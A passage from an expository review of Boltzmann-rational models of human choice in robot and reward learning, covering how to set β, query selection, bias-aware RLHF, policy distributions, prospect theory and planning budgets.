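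More recent work also favours guessing low. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues describe a method that learns a probability distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from them. This avoids solving the person's planning problem again for each candidate reward function. They tested four values of β, ranging from almost random to almost perfect choice, and paired every true value with every assumed one. They ran each pairing with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

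With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one, and slight underestimates were generally better than overestimates. The test compared the probability the learner gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it, which is not quite the same as measuring how well the learner recovered the rewards. All the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule. Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the true β in their main experiments, and its 90% ranges for the rewards contained the true value 90% of the time. This is weak evidence of how reliable the ranges would be for a person whose β is unknown.

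These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong constant β only rescales the inferred reward. The proof covers a learner with unlimited data and rewards of any scale, whereas these learners had a few demonstrations and assumptions that limited the size of the reward.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can ask questions also uses β to decide which question will be most informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that when β is high enough, a demonstration reveals more than a comparison of two options, because the person picks from everything available. When people are very noisy, comparisons are more informative, even if β is the same for both types of feedback.

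Suppose a robot is learning a person's taste from a menu of 20 dishes, of which one is very hot, one very mild, one very sweet and one very sour. The person is equally likely to love any of these four. The dish they love is worth 2 to them, its opposite is worth −2, and every other dish is worth 0. The robot can let the person order from the whole menu, or ask them to choose between the hot dish and the mild one. We can measure the expected information gain in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Knowing the person's taste for certain takes two bits.

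| β | Ordering from the menu | Choosing between hot and mild |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 1 | 0.35 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 2 | 1.36 bits | 0.50 bits |

At β = 0.1, the person orders one of the 16 ordinary dishes 80% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from those orders. The comparison removes those dishes, but it can never give more than half a bit of information on average, because half of the possible people care about neither hot nor mild food. At β = 2, people usually order the dish they love, so the full menu is much more informative.

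The advice to guess low is therefore risky when the robot chooses the questions, though it may be safe for interpreting the answers. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.1, it will ask for the comparison and lose almost two thirds of the information it could have had.

Ghosal and colleagues saw both effects in simulation. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot, and the default was 1 for all three. The default undervalued comparisons, and using the correct β to choose the questions made a large difference. In another test, the default was 10, far above the true values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and using the correct β to interpret the answers mattered more.

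They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having participants steer a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they didn't press a key. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses to the other four and compared the result with assuming β = 1. Fitting helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02), made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), and helped most when the learner could choose between the two (p = 0.0001). People made few mistakes on the comparisons, so a better β had little to correct. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

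A study this small can't supply values of β for other tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including ratings, corrections and scores for groups of similar situations. With error-free feedback, scores for these groups and preferences between them generally worked best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. All the feedback was simulated, and Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each type.

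### Feedback on language models

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. The usual formula for these choices is the Boltzmann rule for two options, typically with β = 1 for every comparison. This treats people as equally reliable on every question.

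Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate β for each comparison. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because the first group is part of the second. A separate language model judges how likely it is that the person's chosen answer reflects a bias, and the method sets

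β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (t − D)))

D is the judge's probability of bias, t is the value of D at which β is one half, and s sets how sharply β changes around that point. Because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, someone who answers the question about Linda correctly keeps a high β.

Using the same lower β for every comparison would not have the same effect. Suppose three out of four people choose the biased answer. The reward model matches this share by scoring the biased answer log(3)/β higher than the correct one, so the biased answer scores higher at any β. The correct answer scores higher only if the comparisons that favour it have more than three times the β of the others. With s = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, scores of 0.3 and 0.7 from the judge give β values of 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of about seven.

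Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated choices in which people picked the biased answer three times out of four, and trained a language model on the resulting rewards. It chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained on the same choices with a fixed β got only about 1.7% right, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Using a random β for each question did no better. When people picked the biased answer five times out of six, the new method's accuracy fell to 53.5%.

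On a second dataset, the training improved accuracy by 8.3 percentage points over the original model, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not statistically significant.

The improvement depends heavily on how often the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. For some biases, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse these errors.

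Here β measures how much to trust a particular answer, and it is estimated from evidence other than the choices themselves. Bobu and colleagues' robot lowers β when a person's actions fit none of the preferences it considers. But when most people make the same mistake, their choices fit a wrong preference very well, so this method would not lower β. Only the judge can identify the mistake, which is a strong reason to use a judge to set β when a good one exists.

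The method is risky because it lets a language model overrule people's stated preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this could be paternalistic, and they defend it only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time. Their datasets also have correct answers, which questions about taste or values may not. On such questions, a judge that marks unusual preferences as biased would remove them from the training data.

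### People who are still learning

So far, the person has known how good each option is. Someone who has just moved to a district doesn't know this, and may try route C a few times before finding out that it is slow. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing the rewards the person receives.

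The only assumption in the first model is that the person's choices become almost as good, on average, as always taking the best option. The observer can then learn little beyond which option is best. Someone who chooses B every day from options A, B and C might think that A and C are terrible, or might like all three equally. The observer can still make good recommendations by suggesting whatever the person did last. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these suggestions is at most one unit more than the person's own loss while learning. But if B becomes unavailable, the observer has no basis for choosing between A and C.

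In the second model, the person follows the Boltzmann rule using their own estimates of the utilities, which gradually approach the true values. The observer can then recover all the utilities, up to a constant, by running the rule backwards:

U(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options)

Here p(a) is the share of choices so far that went to option a. If the total error in the person's estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root.

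This result is more useful, but the observer needs to know β, and the person has to choose every option at least once. At β = 5, someone who already knew the utilities would take route C about once in 500 million trips. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' error bound also gets worse as the least popular option becomes rarer. The observer relies on people's mistakes to compare the options they usually avoid, so can learn little about a very consistent person beyond their favourite.

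The formula also gives early choices as much weight as later ones. Suppose a newcomer picks routes at random for 20 trips and then follows the rule with the true utilities and β = 1. From the average shares after 100 trips, the observer would estimate that B is worth 2.1 units more than C, when the true difference is 4. After 1,000 trips the estimate would be 3.6. Dropping the first 20 trips would correct this, but the observer would have to know when the person had stopped exploring. A person whose choices become steadier may have learned the routes, or may have known them all along and become less careless. The early trips should be treated differently in each case.

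## Errors that follow a pattern

Many people repeat the same mistake for years, such as taking a slow route home when trying the others would soon show them a better one. The central objection to the Boltzmann rule as a model of people is that it can't represent this pattern, because it treats each choice as an independent random draw.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) illustrate the objection with the same three routes, worth 4 (A), 5 (B) and 1 (C). Suppose someone walks to work along A four days in a row. With the utilities fixed and β = 1, the rule still gives B a probability of 72% on day five and A only 27%, the same as on day one, because it treats trips as independent once the utilities are known. The rule gives four trips in a row along A a probability of about 0.5%, so the run is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

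Updating β doesn't solve this. The value that best fits four trips along A is about 0.27, which gives B a probability of 48% and A 36%. A confidence-aware robot would widen its forecast this way, which is sensible after the first surprise. But after a month of trips along A, the best-fitting β would still be about 0.27 and the forecast would be just as wide, even though the person had become predictable. Raising the utility of A would correct the forecast, but only by treating a possible mistake as a preference.

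### Randomness over whole ways of acting

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential but apply it to policies. A policy is a complete way of acting, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person has one policy throughout, and the probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ w(π) × exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, and w(π) is a base weight that doesn't depend on reward. The robot doesn't know which policy the person has, so it updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each action.

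A policy for the three routes is a set of three probabilities, such as 90% for A and 5% for each of the others. If β is 1 and all policies have the same base weight, the forecast for A is 35% on day one. It rises to 52% after one trip along A, 62% after two, 68% after three and 73% after four, which is the figure Laidlaw and Dragan give.

By day five, the rewards hardly affect the forecast in this small example. Without them it would be 71%, based only on how often the person had taken each route. Rewards matter more on day one, and in larger problems where people rarely face exactly the same situation twice. β also affects how much evidence it takes to establish a habit. At β = 10, the forecast for B starts at 88%, and after four trips along A the two routes are about equally likely.

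The same idea could help with motion forecasts. Under the ordinary rule at β = 0, someone who can step forwards, sideways or backwards has a 0.4% chance of taking five backward steps in a row. If the person instead follows one unknown policy at every step, and all policies are equally likely, the chance is 4.8%. A forecast built this way would assign more probability to someone walking steadily in an unexpected direction. However, Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in games, not on pedestrians.

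### Computing the policy distribution

There are far too many policies to go through one by one, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with neural networks:

1. A policy network takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each list of numbers produces a different policy. The main experiments used 1,000 numbers.
2. Training rewards the network for policies that earn a lot and for keeping them diverse. Diversity is hard to measure directly, so a second network learns to distinguish these policies from ones drawn using the base weights alone. The policy network pays a penalty when the two kinds are easy to tell apart.
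3. The software samples 50,000 policies and simulates a game with each. A third network learns to predict the next action in these games from everything the player has done so far.

The third network is used instead of an explicit Bayesian update. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried directly estimating the random numbers behind a person's policy, but this was slower and predicted people less well. If the designer already knows the reward function, none of these steps needs human data.

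The base weights also affect the forecast. Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour policies which nearly always take the same action in the same situation. With three routes and no rewards, one trip along A would raise the forecast for A to 75% under these weights and to 50% under equal weights.

### Predicting cooks in Overcooked

The main test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. The games lasted about three minutes each and were played in three kitchen layouts. The models predicted each player's next action. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann rule was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions. The imitation model had been trained on other people's games in the same kitchens,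 while the policy distribution used data only from the current game.

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these actions, the ordinary rule did better, though the other two models still beat it. The policy distribution then predicted the right action slightly less often than imitation learning. A version without rewards predicted poorly once "stay" was excluded, though it had seemed almost as good as the full model before. This suggests that including the players' goals did improve the predictions.

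The ordinary rule used a fixed β of 10 in this test. A version that updated β might have done somewhat better, but it still couldn't have learned that a particular cook always walks the long way round the counter.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial players to cooperate with each model of a human, then paired them with a simulated partner trained on human recordings. In all three kitchens, players trained with the policy distribution scored better than those trained with the ordinary rule. Letting them remember the partner's earlier actions made little difference, although learning from past actions is the policy distribution's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that players with memory may be harder to train. Training the policy distribution can be unstable and takes more computation than training a single policy.

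### Mistakes about risk

A robot can learn a policy distribution that captures a person's repeated mistakes, but the distribution doesn't explain why the person makes them. Some errors are common enough that a robot could predict them before observing the person. For example, many people prefer a guaranteed reward to a gamble that is worth slightly more on average.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built this preference into the Boltzmann rule using cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward R with a perceived value:

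v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ × (−R)^b for losses

When a and b are below one, the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. When λ is above one, losses count for more than gains. A similar curve distorts the probabilities, so people can overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the average of the perceived values.

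In one task, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points for certain. An unstable one earns 105 if it stands but collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 on average. The ordinary rule therefore can't give the stable tower more than a 50% probability at any β. If a is 0.8 and the person judges the probabilities correctly, the stable tower has a perceived value of 11.0 and the unstable one 8.3. At β = 1, the person then builds the stable tower 94% of the time.

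Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey about this task did choose the stable tower. In a separate survey, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people still chose to stop. The risk-aware model fitted these choices much more closely than the ordinary rule. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the better choice and the two models did equally well.

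The close fits are weak evidence for prospect theory in particular. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the observed shares and then measured how well the models reproduced those same shares. With two options, a model that has five parameters besides β can match almost any share. The surveys show that people made this error, but not that values fitted to one gamble would predict choices in another.

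A laboratory study gives better evidence that the model is useful. Ten people built towers with a real robot arm, which reached for the cups it predicted they would not need. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so a robot using the ordinary rule often reached for the same cup as its partner. With the risk-aware model, the pairs finished sooner and the arm travelled less far, and both differences were statistically significant. Participants slightly preferred the risk-aware robot, but this preference was just short of statistical significance.

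The model needs more data than the ordinary rule because of its extra parameters. The robot also has to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which it could learn for cup towers but may not know for a stranger at a crossing. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people decided whether to compensate for disturbances from a robot they were touching. The prospect-theory model fitted each participant's choices about as well as an ordinary logistic regression, though its psychological detail made the curves easier to interpret.

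### Letting β vary, and adding habits

A simpler change is to let β depend on the situation. A driver may be consistent on an empty road and erratic at a complicated junction. If one β applies to all the options at a junction, the model can represent where people make mistakes, but not a consistent preference for the wrong turning.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, goes further by giving each place along a path its own β, which multiplies the reward earned there. This can make a route with less total reward the more likely choice. Suppose route A has a reward of 4, all from places with β = 1, and route B has a reward of 5, all from places with β = 0.5. B's reward then counts as only 2.5, so A is more than four times as likely as B. But the behaviour would be the same if β were 1 everywhere and B's reward were really 2.5. The method therefore needs data from several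 people who share a goal but differ in skill, because their differences can help separate β from the reward. It recovered the right values in one small simulated grid, but Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on human data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person a β and a bias, which is added to the true reward. Someone with β = 1 who overvalues route A by three units takes it 88% of the time. The bias accounts for the repeated error and β for the remaining noise. When the method estimates the true reward, people with a high β have more influence. It works best when different people have different biases. If everyone overvalues A, the method can't tell from their choices that A is worth less than they think.

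*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a model in which a person follows a habit with some probability and the Boltzmann rule otherwise. Someone who takes A out of habit 80% of the time takes it on 85% of trips in total at β = 1. They would still take A on about 80% of trips if B became 100 units better, because the habit doesn't depend on reward. In Ortega and Braun's version of the rule, a large enough reward overrides any habit.

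A person can also choose an odd plan and carry it out well. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn from a few demonstrations, uses one β for choosing a strategy and another for executing it. Someone who takes a strange route but follows it without straying would have a low β for strategy and a high one for execution, which a model with a single β would have to average.

### Stopping short in the search

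People may also repeat a mistake because finding the better option takes too much thought. The Boltzmann rule doesn't account for this, since the probability of an action depends on how good it is, not on how hard it is to find. If the advantage of route B comes from a shortcut near the end, someone who thinks only two streets ahead will miss it every day.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the amount of planning directly. They assume that people search step by step and stop after a certain number of steps, called their budget. The method estimates each person's or group's typical budget from their behaviour. It works efficiently with any search that can stop at any point and still give an answer, because one long run provides the answers for all shorter budgets.

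They compared the method with related models in three settings. The figures show how often each model made the correct prediction.

| Setting | Comparison model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents in mazes | 20% | 44% |
| People describing colours, grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| People describing colours, grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess moves, grouped by player's rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |

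The maze result is less impressive than it looks because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour with the budget model itself. It does show that β can be a poor substitute for planning depth. The agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, but their fitted values of β did not differ significantly.

With human data, the advantage almost disappears. In chess, the comparison model was another version of the same search, rather than the Boltzmann rule, and its adjustable number set how widely the search explored. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. Inferring these budgets would help an assistant give hints to someone who hadn't looked far enough ahead, but would be less useful for a robot that only has to predict where someone will step next.

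*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) also found limits of this kind. In an experiment on repeated choices across several routes, people applied some of what they learned on one route to the others. They did this more than a planner that treated each route separately, but less than one that combined everything it had learned. A planner with limited reasoning resembled people more closely than either of these planners did.

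### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a robot inferring a person's preferences can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it models the bias correctly.

In a simulated driving example, short-sighted drivers revealed more about their preferences than drivers who planned further ahead. A car has to merge between two others. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care a lot about speed, but merges if they care less. The simulation had four possible reward functions. Watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead gave the robot almost no information about which one was correct, while watching drivers who planned three steps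 ahead gave it about one bit.

Noise can similarly help an observer infer someone's reward function, because how often the person takes a worse route depends on how much lower its utility is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some choices between two actions, an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from a rational person's policy but can identify it completely from a Boltzmann-rational person's policy.

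They also simulated several biases in 20 small random environments, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. At some strength, every bias except one made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour. The exception was a form of prospect theory, so the benefit may not extend to people who avoid risk.

The benefit also disappears if the robot has the wrong model. When it assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For instance, if a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away, the robot infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

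Fixing β at such a high value probably caused part of the damage, since fitting it helped with short-sighted people in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. Chan and colleagues also found that the robot often did much better when it was given the type of bias but not its strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming the Boltzmann rule. These results all come from simulations, and with real people the robot would first have to identify the bias.

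### When one number is enough

A model that approximated the ordinary Boltzmann rule also did poorly in the largest recent comparison. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in the video game Minecraft and tested how well eight models predicted their actions. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took. On people building alone, the Boltzmann-like model scored 12.23, the best imitation model 1.89, and the best model combining imitation with planning 1.98. If these figures use natural logarithms, the Boltzmann-like model typically gave the real action a probability of about five in a million, compared with about 15% for the best imitation model.

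A model could predict the next action well and still fail to reproduce a whole session. After 20 minutes, people had built 95% of the house and the combined model had built 91%. The imitation model had built only 71% when playing alone, probably because its small errors accumulated. The Boltzmann-like model worked far too fast, finishing 79% in the first three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Adding a goal to an imitation model therefore seems worthwhile for forecasts many steps ahead.

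Doing a task well and predicting what people will do in it are different skills. *S1CogBench* (2026), which tests AI models on psychology experiments, includes a planning task in which one model earned nearly the highest possible reward but predicted human choices worse than uniform guessing. Another model earned no reward but ranked second among the open models at predicting human choices. In a different task, one model led on both measures, so a model can have both skills.

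The best defence of the Boltzmann rule is that a robot can use it with only a goal, a map and one number, before it has any data on how people behave in a particular place. The Minecraft models needed only 18 recorded sessions, but the people in those sessions were doing the same task in the same environment as in the test. An imitation model trained in one building may fail in the next, whereas distance to the door means the same thing in both. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge this advantage, and their policy distribution shares it, though it requires a long computation beforehand for each new environment.

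The ordinary rule also works better when one option is clearly best. When one option had a much higher average reward, the drivers in Kwon and colleagues' study chose it 93% of the time. Modelling their attitude to risk would add little there. Risk attitude matters most when the averages are close and one option is much less certain, as with the two towers. Planning limits matter when the best option is hard to find, which happens often in chess but less often in an open room.

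How best to handle repeated mistakes depends largely on how long the robot watches the person. A delivery robot that passes the same office worker every morning can learn that they always walk round the left side of a table, and a policy distribution would use this. A quadcopter that meets a stranger for four seconds is unlikely to see any behaviour repeated. It may do better with the ordinary rule and a β that falls quickly, as long as its fallback covers someone walking steadily the wrong way.
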